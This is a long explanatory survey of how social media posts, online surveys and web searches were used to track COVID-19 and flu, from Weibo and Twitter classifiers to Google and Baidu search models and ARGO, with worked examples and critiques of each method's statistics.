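Here ΔC(t) is the change in new reported cases from the day before, and ΔS is the same for sick posts. The sums run over the previous 20 days. I(t) equals 1 only on 12 February 2020, when Hubei, the province around Wuhan, adopted wider diagnostic criteria and its reported cases jumped. If the b terms improve the fit, sick posts contain information that past case counts don't.

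Sick posts explained a further 12.8% of the variance in the daily changes, after adjustment for the extra terms. The weights on sick posts from 1 to 14 days earlier were all clearly positive. Other COVID-19 posts also had some predictive power, but less.

The study's best-known result is that sick posts predicted cases up to 14 days ahead of official statistics, meaning that posts up to 14 days old still improved the prediction. The equation itself predicts only one day ahead, because it uses posts and cases up to the previous day. A two-week forecast would have to leave out the most recent 13 days of both, and the team did not test one. The team also fitted and evaluated the equation, which has 42 coefficients, on the same 122 days, so some of the improvement may come from overfitting.

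Sick posts helped predict case counts up to 19 days ahead in Hubei, but only 2 to 8 days ahead in the rest of mainland China. Tests were very scarce in Hubei, and many residents turned to Weibo to ask for tests and care. A long wait for a test lengthens the gap between post and case report, so part of the lead came from slow official counting. The posts were still useful, perhaps most of all where testing had broken down, but the lead would probably be shorter in a place with quick tests.

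### How a small error rate hides an outbreak

A classifier's mistakes matter more when the posts it is meant to find are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 posts report a real illness, and that a classifier flags 90% of these and 1% of the rest. It flags 900 real reports and 9,990 others, so only about 8% of the flagged posts report a real illness.

| Situation | Posts | Real reports | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
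|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Illness doubles | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 9,980 | 11,780 |
| Error rate rises from 1% to 1.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 10,989 | 11,889 |
| News doubles the number of posts | 2,000,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 19,990 | 20,890 |

When illness doubles, the total rises by only about 8%. A tiny increase in the error rate, perhaps because people have started joking about coughs, raises the total by 9%. A burst of news nearly doubles it even though no more people are ill.

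A stricter keyword filter reduces the problem. Suppose it cuts the million posts to 50,000 and keeps 900 of the 1,000 real reports. The same classifier then flags 810 real reports and 491 irrelevant posts, and a doubling of illness raises the count by 62%. In practice the error rate would also rise, because the irrelevant posts that pass a good filter are the ones most like real reports. Narrowing the category can also help. *Analyzing Mentions of Death in Covid 19 Tweets* (2024) found that keeping only tweets about a personal COVID-19 death improved the match with official deaths in six countries.

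This arithmetic matters for the Weibo study because its classifier flagged so few posts. If the classifier found 90% of real reports of sickness and wrongly flagged 1% of other posts, about 30% of the posts it flagged were false positives. If it wrongly flagged 3% of other posts, that share rises to about 91%. The published scores aren't enough to tell which error rate is closer. The classifier's accuracy was 88.8%, but labeling every post "other" would have been right about 97% of the time on posts with the same mix as the full collection. The test posts therefore probably included a much larger share of real reports, which makes a classifier's flags look more reliable than they are in use.

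### Tweets inside an epidemic model

Rosato and colleagues put tweets into a compartmental model rather than comparing them directly with cases. A compartmental model divides a population into groups and calculates how many people move between them each day. Their model extended the standard version with five groups: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, recovered and dead.

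The model's software searches for infection histories that would produce the recorded deaths. Death records are fairly reliable, but deaths lag infections, so many different histories of the past few weeks fit them equally well. Adding tweets narrows the possibilities. The team assumed that each day's expected number of symptom tweets is a weighted sum of new infections on that day and earlier days, with the actual number varying randomly around it. A history in which infections had collapsed would then fit badly if symptom tweets were still rising.

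The model nowcasts how many people are in each group, but nobody knows the true numbers. The team therefore compared its forecasts of deaths over the next seven days with those from a version that used only data on deaths. Adding tweets reduced the average error by 6% in the 50 US states, about the same as adding test results (5%). In 18 other countries, 16 of them in Latin America, tweets reduced the error by 17%, test results by 6% and both together by 24%.

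*Extracting Self-Reported COVID-19 Symptom Tweets and Twitter Movement Mobility Origin/Destination Matrices*, the team's 2023 journal article, reports that tweets improved the forecasts in 26 states, worsened them in 22 and made no difference in two. The reported improvement is 148% for New Hampshire and 127% for Utah. An absolute error cannot fall by more than 100%, so the team must have calculated these percentages in some other way. The average improvement across the other 48 states is 0.6%. Each state's figure covers only three forecast weeks.

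The gains look more solid outside the United States, where forecasts improved in 11 of 18 countries. Tweets may be more useful where testing is limited, as the Hubei results also suggest. However, a good classifier did not guarantee better forecasts. The Italian classifier scored highest among the five languages, but adding its counts made the forecasts for Italy 29% worse.

In England's seven health service regions, tweets made forecasts 2% worse on average. Hospital admissions reduced the error by 22%, and calls to 111, the health service's advice line, reduced it by 17%. Reports from the ZOE app, in which people logged their own symptoms, more than doubled the error. The researchers suspected that many app users with symptoms did not have COVID-19.

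### Language models as classifiers

Since then, language models have taken over much of the sorting. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Infectious Disease Surveillance*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several language models and some older methods to find people reporting their own infection. Where Rosato and colleagues used 1,300 English tweets, they used 115,214 hand-labelled tweets. With that many labelled examples, the choice of model made little difference. BLOOM, an open language model, was right 94.8% of the time, and a support vector machine, a much older technique, 93.6%. On the F1 score, which balances missed reports against false ones, the support vector machine was slightly ahead, 93.3% to 93.0%.

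BLOOM found 317,500 self-reports from 262,278 users in 7.3 million tweets. The daily count of self-reports ran an average of 7.63 days ahead of reported cases. But its first sharp peak, of 1,495 self-reports, came on 2 October 2020, the day Donald Trump announced that he had tested positive. Xie and colleagues say the news led other people to report their own infections. The classifier may also have counted quotations and parodies of the announcement as self-reports. Classifying posts more accurately does not remove the media effect, because news can also prompt a burst of true reports.

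The larger gain from language models is needing few human labels. In *Real-Time Influenza Surveillance Using DeepSeek-Augmented BERT Classification on Chinese Social Media*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one to help track flu in Guangdong province. They gave DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, written rules and had it label 2,500 Weibo posts. Two annotators checked 200 of its labels and disagreed with 17. The team then trained a much smaller model on the 2,500 labels and used it to sort 99,158 posts. It classified 70% of them as not reporting flu-like illness.

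On test posts the small model was right 85.1% of the time, against 64.5% for a keyword rule. The finished index improved much less. Its weekly changes had a correlation of 0.52 with those in official figures, compared with 0.48 for the keyword index, a difference well within the margin of error. This may be partly because the index divides reports of illness by all the posts collected that week, all of which contained flu words. If illness and talk about flu double together, the index doesn't change.

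Chen and colleagues also report that the index rose and peaked a week before the official figures. But they had only one season of data, and because the data were weekly, one week was the shortest lead they could have found. The correlation was strongest with no lag.

Some researchers use language models for more than yes-or-no labels. In 2025, *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics* had them judge the probable size, severity and cause of conjunctivitis outbreaks from real and invented posts. These methods have a new weakness, because the company that runs a model can withdraw it. The DeepSeek version that Chen and colleagues used is no longer available at the same address, so nobody can repeat the labelling exactly.

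### Asking Facebook users instead

The COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey used a questionnaire instead of a classifier. Carnegie Mellon's Delphi group ran the US version from 6 April 2020. Each day, Facebook drew a new random sample of its adult users within each state and showed them an invitation at the top of their news feed (Salomon, Reinhart and colleagues, 2021, *The US COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey*). Those who clicked went to a questionnaire run by Carnegie Mellon.

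The university stored the survey answers separately from respondents' identities, which Facebook held. The only link was a random number that Facebook assigned to each person it sent to the survey. According to Facebook Research's *Weights and Methodology Brief for the COVID-19 Symptom Survey* (2020), the universities sent back the random numbers of people who had finished the survey, and Facebook calculated a weight for each of them without seeing any answers.

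The weights correct for differences in response rates and for differences between Facebook's users and the state's population. Suppose Facebook invites 10,000 young men and 10,000 older women in a state, and 100 of the men and 400 of the women respond. In the first step, each man gets a weight of 100 and each woman 25, the inverse of their response rates, so that each group represents 10,000 Facebook users. In the second step, Facebook scales the weights to the state's population. If 1.2 million young men and 900,000 older women live there, each man who responded represents 12,000 people and each woman 2,250.

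Weighting can correct only for the variables it includes. Women made up 66% of the raw US sample and 52% after weighting, close to their 51% share of the population. Facebook's weights did not include education, and adults who had not finished high school made up 4% of the weighted sample but 12% of the population. This gap stayed the same over the first year. A steady gap distorts the level of an estimate more than its trend, but it can cause serious errors when the answer depends on education, and the survey later overstated how many Americans were vaccinated.

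The first questions covered symptoms in the respondent and household, existing illnesses, contacts, mental health and money. On 15 April 2020 Delphi added a question about sick people the respondent knew personally in the local community. Questions about masks and test results followed in September, and questions about vaccination in December. Loss of smell or taste was the symptom that best distinguished COVID-19 from other illnesses. It was reported by 34% of people who had recently tested positive, compared with 1.2% of everyone else.

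The University of Maryland ran a sister survey in other countries from 23 April 2020. *Global monitoring of the impact of the COVID-19 pandemic through online surveys* (Astley, Tuli and colleagues, 2021) analysed 31 million responses from 114 countries and territories up to December 2020. The community question, rather than the questions about people's own symptoms, produced the signal that best matched official data.

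Sample size probably explains much of this. If 350 people in a county answer on a given day and 1% of residents are ill, an average of 3.5 respondents will be ill, and chance alone will typically move that number by about half. If 20% of residents know someone who is ill, the average is 70, and chance typically moves it by about a tenth. However, the share of people who know someone ill doesn't measure incidence, because several respondents may report the same sick neighbour and people who know more neighbours report more illness.

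According to Delphi Group's *Delphi's COVID-19 Trends and Impact Surveys (CTIS)*, about 40,000 people answered the US survey daily until it ended on 25 June 2022. Delphi used the results in its forecasts. The survey data are now easier to get than most of the tweets from those years. *COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey (CTIS), United States, 2020-2022* (Reinhart, Mejia and Tibshirani, 2025) archives them with weekly and monthly summaries that anyone can download, but researchers must sign an agreement to get the individual-level files.

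### Who can still get the posts

Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023. Until then, its academic programme let approved researchers download up to 10 million tweets a month for free. Xie and colleagues, who kept collecting until April 2024, describe their system as "hugely expensive" to run because of the limits on X's public interface. The change also affects old data, because many public collections, including the one that began in January 2020, list only tweet IDs, and new users have to fetch the text from X.

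The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers another route to platform data. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give qualifying researchers access to public data. Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also request non-public data. Both kinds of access are for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to public health. A study of how vaccine rumours spread on a platform easily fits that purpose, but counting fevers reported in posts may not, because the platform doesn't cause them. Enforcement has also been slow. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

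Weibo is still partly usable. Chen and colleagues collected 389,959 posts from 2025 through its official interface, but Chinese law prevents them from publishing the raw text.

Researchers who obtain posts must also deal with automated accounts. Chen and colleagues removed 52,339 posts, 13% of their collection, that they attributed to institutions or bots, and Shen and colleagues filtered bots out of their user pool. Neither team published its counts with the bots left in, so the size of the distortion is unknown. Its direction depends on what the bots write. If a day brings 500 genuine reports of illness and 500 automated imitations, a doubling of illness raises the total by 50%, and so does a doubling of the bots' output. Bots that write about other things lower the rate of sick posts when researchers divide by all posts. If a platform deletes spam accounts that wrote a fifth of its posts,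 the number of sick posts per million rises by 25% overnight.

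## Estimating infections from symptom searches without case counts

Google Flu Trends was trained on five years of CDC figures, but in March 2020 no country had even a few weeks of good figures on COVID-19. Public Health England's blog post *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) explained that England had mostly tested hospital patients and key health service workers. Confirmed cases therefore represented people with severe disease rather than everyone infected.

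A model trained on case counts depends on the testing policy in place during training. Suppose 10,000 people fall ill in a week and make 20,000 symptom searches, and 500 of them test positive. The model learns a ratio of one case per 40 searches. If testing then quadruples, an identical outbreak produces 20,000 searches and 2,000 confirmed cases, but the model still estimates 500.

### A score built from 381 patients

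*Tracking COVID-19 using online search* (Lampos, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) started from data on patients' symptoms instead of case counts. The data came from FF100 ("first few hundred"), a survey in which British health officials recorded the share of 381 early COVID-19 patients who had each of 19 symptoms.

For each symptom, the team chose search terms in the local language and added up how often people used them, according to the Google Health Trends API. A 20th group held terms for the disease itself, such as "covid-19". The team smoothed each of the 20 series over the past 14 days and removed any straight-line trend. It then rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1, so that common searches such as cough would not swamp rare ones such as loss of smell. The score for a day is a weighted average:

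g = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₂₀)

Here x is a group's rescaled value and w is the share of FF100 patients with that symptom. In an example with invented weights, cough has a weight of 0.75, loss of smell 0.25 and coronavirus terms 1. If their values on some day are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, the score is (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.55.

The team gave the coronavirus terms a weight of 1 because people with symptoms would probably also search for the disease. But no symptom can have a weight above 1, so the terms most exposed to news coverage count at least as much as any symptom.

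The symptom weights are also a problem because they measure how often patients have a symptom, not how often they search for it. In addition, the most common symptoms of COVID-19 are also symptoms of a cold. When Lampos and colleagues later compared searches with confirmed cases in four English-speaking countries, cough, fatigue and fever were not among the best predictors. Among symptoms, "blue face" contributed most to the estimates, followed by loss of smell. The team concluded that rarer symptoms may be more informative, but the score gives more weight to common ones. This ranking comes from a single wave, though, and some of it looks accidental. For example, searches for sneezing had a correlation of 0.55 with cases, perhaps because the wave overlapped with the pollen season.

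To tell an epidemic from an ordinary winter, the team calculated the same score for September 2011 to September 2019, averaged it by time of year, and drew a band of two standard deviations around the average. In spring 2020 the score rose above this seasonal average in all eight countries studied, and in most it fell steeply after governments introduced distancing measures. In Greece it fell below the seasonal average. Distancing probably suppressed colds and flu as well, and the score cannot separate them from COVID-19.

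The published curves are cleaner than those officials could have seen at the time, because they use later data. The team smoothed them with a seven-day average centred on each day, so the value for a Monday includes searches up to Thursday. Rescaling each group to its highest value also requires later data, as it does in Google Trends.

### Subtracting the news

Worried people who were not infected also searched for symptoms. Lampos and colleagues assumed that the score g is the sum of a part due to infection, g_p, and a part due to concern, g_c. They expressed the infection part as a fraction γ of the score, g_p = γg, and had to estimate γ for each day.

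They measured news coverage as the share of articles that mentioned COVID-19, m. In their collection of 10.1 million articles from eight countries, about 2.5 million did. They fitted two autoregressive models to the previous 56 days of data. One predicts the score from its own last two values, and the other also uses the news:

g(t) = w₁g(t−1) + w₂g(t−2) + b₁

g(t) = w₁g(t−1) + w₂g(t−2) + v₁m(t) + v₂m(t−1) + v₃m(t−2) + b₂

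Each model then predicts the next day's score, which was not in its training data. The first model's error is ε₁ and the second's is ε₂. If the news does not reduce the error, γ is 1 and the score is unchanged. Otherwise γ = ε₂ / ε₁. With errors of 0.10 and 0.08, γ is 0.8, so the correction lowers a score of 0.5 to 0.4, on the assumption that worry accounts for the other 0.1. The team smoothed γ over seven days before using it.

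The step from a ratio of errors to a share of searches is an assumption. Nothing in the two equations implies it, and it is easy to construct cases where it fails:

- Suppose nobody is infected and worried people make the same number of searches every day. Yesterday's score predicts today's perfectly, the news cannot improve on that, and γ is 1. The method attributes every search to infection.
- Suppose every search comes from an infected person and newspapers report the outbreak as it grows. Coverage now helps to predict searches, γ falls below 1, and the method discards real illness.
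- Suppose the true score is 0.500 and the models predict 0.502 and 0.501. Both are almost exactly right, but their errors are 0.002 and 0.001, so γ is 0.5 and the score is halved.

Because γ cannot exceed 1, chance can only lower the score. On some days the model with news will do better by luck, and the correction will remove searches even if news has no effect. This cannot have mattered much outside the peaks, where the correction lowered the scores by only 3.3% on average. In the two weeks on either side of each country's peak, it lowered them by 16.4%. The method cannot show whether worry accounted for a sixth of the searches in those weeks or for half.

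Lampos and colleagues offered other evidence that infection drove most of the signal. For more than 70% of the search terms in the other countries, a Granger test found that the Italian outbreak did not help predict searches, as it might have if alarming news from Italy had been driving them. In *Estimating COVID-19 prevalence using web search activity*, a summary of the work, the team acknowledged that the test may mislead because the virus could have been spreading in Italy and elsewhere at the same time. Another group concluded that the media drove most COVID-19 searching, but Lampos and colleagues disputed this finding because it rested on very few terms.

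### Borrowing a model from Italy

The team's second method, transfer learning, does use case counts, but from a different country. Italy had the first major outbreak in Europe, so a model could be trained to relate Italian searches to Italian cases, then applied to searches in countries at an earlier stage of the epidemic.

The model was an elastic net, a penalised regression that chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

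‖y − Sw − b‖² + λ₁‖w‖₁ + λ₂‖w‖²

Here y is the daily number of confirmed cases in Italy and S holds the frequencies of 54 Italian queries. The first term measures how badly the model fits. The other two penalise large weights, and a larger λ₁ pushes more weights to zero. For each day from 17 February to 24 May 2020, the team trained 100,000 models across the whole range of λ₁ values and kept those that used between 3 and 49 queries, about 84,600 models a day on average.

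The team then matched each Italian query to the query in the other country, from the same symptom group, whose frequency tracked it most closely. Because the epidemics were at different stages, they first shifted the series by up to 45 days in either direction. In the best alignment from mid-March on, the United States was about 14 days behind Italy, the United Kingdom 13 and Greece just over 1.

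Finally, the team rescaled the foreign queries to the Italian average and averaged the predictions of all the models. If Britons looked up loss of smell half as often as Italians, the method doubled the British figures before applying the Italian weights. This adjustment makes sense if Britons simply search less, but it erases a real difference if they searched less because fewer of them were ill. The method can therefore estimate the rise and fall of an epidemic but not its size, and the paper presents only standardised trends.

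A transferred model also reproduces the delays of Italian testing, and its estimates ran about five days behind the symptom score. The team considered it less affected by searches made out of worry, since a query that rises with anxiety but not with cases should get little weight. This protection is limited because cases and anxiety rose together in Italy in March 2020, and a regression cannot easily separate them.

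### A lead of 6 days, or 31

To measure how far the corrected symptom score led confirmed cases, Lampos and colleagues shifted each country's case curve back in time until it best matched the score. The best shift was 6 days in Australia, 10 in France, 12 in Greece, 14 in Italy, 20 in the United States, 24 in the United Kingdom and 31 in Canada, an average of 16.7. The average excludes South Africa, where the shift was 53 days, perhaps because testing was limited. Without the news correction, the average lead was 1.7 days longer, which fits the idea that people began to worry before they fell ill.

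The team could find these shifts only after the wave had happened. An official watching searches climb in March 2020 could not have known whether cases would follow in one week or four. The data also covered only one wave per country, and two curves that each rise and fall once will match well at some shift.

Part of the lead may come from changes in testing rather than early warning. In the invented example below, infections peak in the first week and every detected infection is reported immediately, but laboratories detect a growing share of infections.

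| Week | New infections | Share detected | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| 2 | 900 | 7% | 63 |
| 3 | 800 | 9% | 72 |
| 4 | 700 | 10% | 70 |

Reported cases peak two weeks after infections, so a search series that followed infections perfectly would appear to lead cases by two weeks even if no report were late. Deaths depend less on testing, and searches led them more consistently. The average lead over deaths was 22.1 days, with an interval of 17.4 to 26.9, compared with an interval of 10.2 to 23.2 for cases.

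England had a better reference series. In a scheme run by the Royal College of General Practitioners, family doctors swabbed a sample of their patients, including many without typical COVID-19 symptoms, so the share testing positive depended less on access to testing. The correlation with that share was 0.816 for the raw symptom score, 0.855 for the news-corrected score and 0.954 for the model transferred from Italy.

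These are the most encouraging results in the paper, but they rest on only about 13 weekly values, because the scheme began testing for the virus on 24 February and the study ended on 24 May. That is far too few to show that the news correction caused the rise from 0.816 to 0.855. The ranking also partly favours series that move later. The symptom score moved at least a week before the swab results, so it could not match them perfectly in the same week. The transferred model moved later, so it matched them better.

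The paper also used searches to forecast deaths, a different task that requires past death counts.

### What Public Health England did with the score

The team posted the first version of *Tracking COVID-19 using online search* (2020) on 18 March 2020, five days before the United Kingdom's first national lockdown. From that month, the team sent its scores every week to Public Health England, which printed them in its weekly surveillance report.

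Besides the score, the agency followed calls to the 111 advice line, visits to family doctors and emergency departments, outbreaks in care homes, and FluSurvey, an online panel of volunteers who reported their symptoms. According to Lampos and colleagues, officials expected a change in trend to appear in searches before it appeared in the other sources. They read the fall in the score that spring as an early sign that distancing was working.

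A single change in search scores is hard to interpret. Public Health England's *Weekly Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Surveillance Report* (2020) for 17 to 23 August showed a rise in both the overall score and the news-corrected one. Confirmed cases, however, fell from 6,871 to 5,965, and the indicators from doctors, emergency departments and the advice line were stable. The agency concluded that activity was stable nationally and did not explain the rise in searches. England's second wave followed in the autumn, so the searches may have reflected its beginning. They may equally have reflected late-summer colds or a week of worrying headlines, and the report offered no way to tell which.

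### Germany's missing infections

Once testing became widespread, researchers could ask how many infections the official counts still missed. Maaß (2022), in *Shedding light on dark figures*, tried to estimate this number, known as the "dark figure", for Germany using Google Trends.

Maaß collected weekly search volumes for the German terms for corona test, quarantine, test centre, loss of smell and loss of taste. From March 2020 to May 2021, their rank correlations with reported cases ranged from 0.59 to 0.81. Maaß assumed that searches would correlate perfectly with true infections, and took the gap between the observed correlation and 1 as the dark figure of unreported infections. In the first wave the average correlation was 0.69, giving a dark figure of 31%. The dark figure was 19% in the summer of 2020, 43% in the winter and 28% in the spring of 2021. After allowing for infections without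 symptoms, Maaß estimated that the true number of infections was 1.43 to 1.72 times the reported number.

The calculation does not work because, as with Flu Trends, a correlation does not measure level. If laboratories confirm exactly one infection in ten every week, the rank correlation is 1 and the calculation gives a dark figure of zero, even though 90% of infections are missed. If they confirm every infection but noise in the search data lowers the correlation to 0.6, it gives a dark figure of 40%, even though no infections are missed.

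Maaß acknowledged that the method could never give a dark figure above 100% and described the results as a minimum. A random sample in the district of Heinsberg, the site of an early superspreading event, found five times as many infections as the official count. Maaß considered the district untypical because of its carnival celebrations, but the 31% that the method adds for the first wave is still far below the Heinsberg result.

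The supporting evidence is also weak. Maaß reported a Granger test in which searches helped to predict cases, but the equation for cases has 85 coefficients (14 weekly lags of six series, plus a constant) and the whole study period has only 139 weeks. Search data for individual states were so sparse that Maaß dropped the three least populous states. The changes in correlation over time may still be informative, since the match was worst in the winter wave, when holidays disrupted testing and reporting, but they cannot be converted into a number of infections.

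### China after mass testing

China ended its zero-COVID policy on 7 December 2022, and official case reports gradually stopped, according to *Topic and Trend Analysis of Weibo Discussions About COVID-19 Medications*. Testing became voluntary as the Omicron variant was infecting most of the population. Many people turned to Baidu, China's largest search engine, which publishes an index of search volume by city.

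Some of them used it to make forecasts. On 11 December an economist known online as "chenqin" used searches for "fever" to predict that COVID cases would peak in many cities before the Spring Festival in late January, according to Pandaily's *Chinese Economist Uses Baidu Search Data to Forecast Future COVID Cases*. Others used it to follow the outbreak as it happened. Caixin's *Online Searches for ‘Fever’ Peak in Beijing, Baidu Data Shows* (2022) reported on 20 December that fever searches in Beijing had been falling since the 12th.

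*Mapping the Characteristics of Respiratory Infectious Disease Epidemics in China* (2024) estimated peaks in 255 cities from fever searches. *Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China after sudden exit from ‘zero-COVID’* gives the date when the national share of positive tests was highest, which allows a check on the timing. For comparison, the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) put the national peak at more than 7 million infections a day, according to The Business Standard's *China says peak Covid infections exceeded 7 million daily*.

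| Measure | Area | Peak in December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for "fever" | Beijing | 12th |
| Share of tests that were positive | Beijing | 14th |
| Searches for "fever", median city | Northern China | 18th |
| Searches for "fever", median city | Southern China | 20th |
| New infections, later official estimate | China | about the 22nd |
| Share of tests that were positive | China | 25th |

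Searches peaked a few days before the official measures and correctly showed Beijing ahead of the rest of the country, which was useful in a month when officials published little else. It is less clear that searches detected the start of the wave. The 2024 study dated a city's onset to the day its fever searches rose above a high threshold and stayed there for a week. The median onset was 9 December in northern cities and 11 December in southern ones, two and four days after the end of zero-COVID, which was probably the biggest health news in China since 2020. Infections were certainly spreading, but a nationwide rush to read about fever would have produced the same dates. No reference data existed to check the results city by city.

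*The lead time and geographical variations of Baidu Search Index* found that the lead of searches over official case counts was also closely related to the intensity of testing. In early 2022, while mass testing was still in force, searches about the epidemic ran four weeks ahead of cases in Shanghai and one to three days ahead in Tianjin, but had no lead in Shenzhen.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Methods on COVID-19 Epidemic Curve Estimation during Emergency*, went further and estimated how many people in Beijing had been infected. They first trained a neural network on data for 2013 to 2018 to estimate the number of patients with flu-like illness at 419 hospitals from searches for six terms, including fever, cough and anti-fever medicine. On a later flu season, it explained about 65% of the variation in that number. They then subtracted the usual seasonal level of flu-like illness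 from the network's estimates for late 2022 and added people without symptoms, taken to be 30% of infections. Finally, they fitted a compartmental model of the kind Rosato's team used for tweets.

The estimated peak was 1.66 million new infections on 12 December, with 80% of the city infected by the 17th and 97.5% by 15 January. The peak date agrees well with test results and with a separate modelling study. The totals are much less certain. The search and hospital data ended on 9 December, so all later figures are forecasts. The fitted rates imply that each early case infected about four others (a transmission rate of 1.00 a day divided by a recovery rate of 0.25). In a model where everyone mixes evenly and nobody starts out immune, such an epidemic always infects about 98% of people. The 97.5% therefore follows from the equations once the early growth rate is set. Zhang and colleagues suspected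 that the figure was too high, because their model ignored people who stayed at home.

They also assumed that people's reasons for searching had not changed. This is doubtful because the network was trained on ordinary flu seasons and applied to a week when many healthy people were probably looking for fever medicine to keep at home.

Researchers still have only limited official data from that winter. *Developing predictive models for COVID-19 positive tests* (2025) trained a model on Baidu searches and had to extract the daily numbers of positive tests from a published chart with tracing software.

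### Counting deaths from searches for funerals

Official death counts were as incomplete as case counts. The government reported about 60,000 COVID-19 deaths in health facilities between early December and 12 January. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used obituaries and Baidu searches to estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes beyond those expected in normal times.

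Three universities, two in Beijing and one in Harbin, publish obituaries for all current and retired staff who die. One study used these to estimate the rise in deaths in the two places, and measured the rise in searches for funeral parlours, cremation, crematoriums and burial in every province. It assumed that the ratio of the rise in deaths to the rise in searches was the same everywhere. For example, if searches rose by 100% in Beijing while deaths rose by 200%, a province where searches rose by 80% would have had a 160% rise in deaths. Multiplying each province's estimated rise by its expected deaths gave a national total of 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January, with an interval from 0.71 to 4.43 million.

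The interval is wide because the ratio for the whole country is based on 203 obituaries. University staff are also older and better off than most Chinese people, which could bias the estimate in either direction. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Huang et al., 2023) also used searches about mourning and funerals and estimated about 713,000 excess deaths from December to February.

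Fung, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID*, reviewed seven studies of the wave and rated both Baidu studies as having a high risk of bias. They stress that the two studies started from different numbers of expected deaths, 2.2 million for Huang and colleagues and 1.3 million for Xiao and colleagues. Much of that gap exists because Huang and colleagues covered three months and Xiao and colleagues covered two. Per day, the expected numbers are fairly close, at about 24,400 and 21,000. The estimates of actual deaths differ far more, at about 32,300 and 51,200 a day. Even if deaths in February had been normal, Huang and colleagues' estimate for December and January would be only about 36,000 a day. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from how the two teams estimated deaths from searches.

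Official death registers from parts of Shanghai favour the higher estimate. Two studies in the review used them and found that deaths were 154% above normal in one town and 174% above normal in one district. Xiao and colleagues had estimated 176% for the whole city. The town and district are a small sample and may have had older residents than the rest of Shanghai, but this is one of the few cases where a search-based estimate from that winter can be compared with a real count.

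### The American data pause of 2025

The CDC's respiratory virus figures paused in the autumn of 2025 for a different reason, a government shutdown. The Sick Times' *National COVID-19 trends, October 14* (2025) could update only one of its usual four national measures that week, the level of the virus in wastewater measured by WastewaterSCAN, an independent network. In mid-November, after the shutdown had ended, the CDC's own wastewater figures had still not changed, according to Axios' *Health data staggers back post-shutdown* (2025).

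Public dashboards still showed Google searches during the pause, but did not use them to track COVID-19. The dashboard run by PopHIVE, a project at Yale, counted searches for "RSV" (respiratory syncytial virus). At the end of October, both these searches and electronic health records showed the first rise in Florida, where the RSV season usually begins. For COVID-19, the dashboard relied on those records and on Delphi's figures for doctor visits and hospital admissions, which put the peak in early to mid-September.

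Even the RSV series needed a correction for healthy people's searches. PopHIVE adjusts it statistically to remove searches about RSV immunisation, since people who look up a vaccine are usually not ill. Lampos and colleagues faced a harder problem. Searches about vaccines can often be identified by their wording, but a worried person and a sick one can both type "fever". Surveillance was also much better equipped than in March 2020. Wastewater networks and large collections of health records could track COVID-19 without the CDC, and neither depends on what people search for.

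## Combining search data with past case counts

The search-based estimates for early 2020 and for China's winter wave were made without reliable case counts. Where reasonably good counts exist, researchers can add search data to an autoregressive model of those counts and compare it with the same model without searches to see how much the searches contribute.

Influenza researchers had developed a way to combine search data with past case counts before the pandemic. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) introduced the ARGO model, short for AutoRegression with GOogle search data. Several COVID-19 forecasts were adaptations of it.

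### The ARGO equation

ARGO estimates the share of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness, the same CDC series that Google Flu Trends tried to match. It estimates the current week from official figures up to the week before and searches up to the present:

y(t) = μ + Σ αⱼ · y(t−j) + Σ βᵢ · Xᵢ(t) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is the logit of the CDC's share in week t, a transformation Google had also used. The first sum runs over the previous 52 weeks, so the model includes last week's level and the level at this time last year. Xᵢ(t) is the logarithm of the search volume for term i in the current week, and the second sum runs over 100 terms. The constant μ sets the general level, and ε is the error.

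Google Flu Trends summed its 45 queries into one number. ARGO weights each term separately, so it can drop a term that stops tracking flu and keep the others.

The 100 terms came from Google Correlate, a public tool that returned the queries whose history best matched a data series the user supplied. When the team gave it CDC figures up to March 2009, the list included "march vacation" and "basketball standings", chance matches like those Google's engineers had found. A second list, based on data that included the 2009 pandemic, was mostly flu terms.

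The team derived the equation from a statistical model in which a week's searches depend only on that week's level of flu, not on news coverage. This simplification is tolerable in an ordinary winter but poor in a pandemic.

### More search terms than weeks

ARGO fits 153 weights (52 for past flu levels, 100 for search terms and one for the constant) to the previous 104 weeks of data. Because there are more weights than data points, infinitely many sets of weights fit those weeks perfectly but give different predictions.

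With too little data, models that fit equally well can make very different predictions. Suppose there is only one week of data, in which flu stood at 4%, the search index for "fever" at 20 and the index for "basketball" at 40. Multiplying the fever index by 0.2 gives 4%, and so does multiplying the basketball index by 0.1. If the fever index rises to 30 the next week and the basketball index falls to 10, the first model predicts 6% and the second 1%.

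ARGO therefore uses the lasso, a penalised regression like the elastic net that Lampos and colleagues trained on Italian data, but with only one kind of penalty. It chooses the weights that minimise

Σ [y(t) − ŷ(t)]² + λ · (Σ |αⱼ| + Σ |βᵢ|)

where ŷ(t) is the model's estimate for week t and λ sets how much each weight costs. In the simplest case, where terms share a common scale and do not overlap, the penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each weight and stops at zero. If that amount is 0.2, a weight of 0.9 becomes 0.7 and a weight of 0.15 becomes 0.

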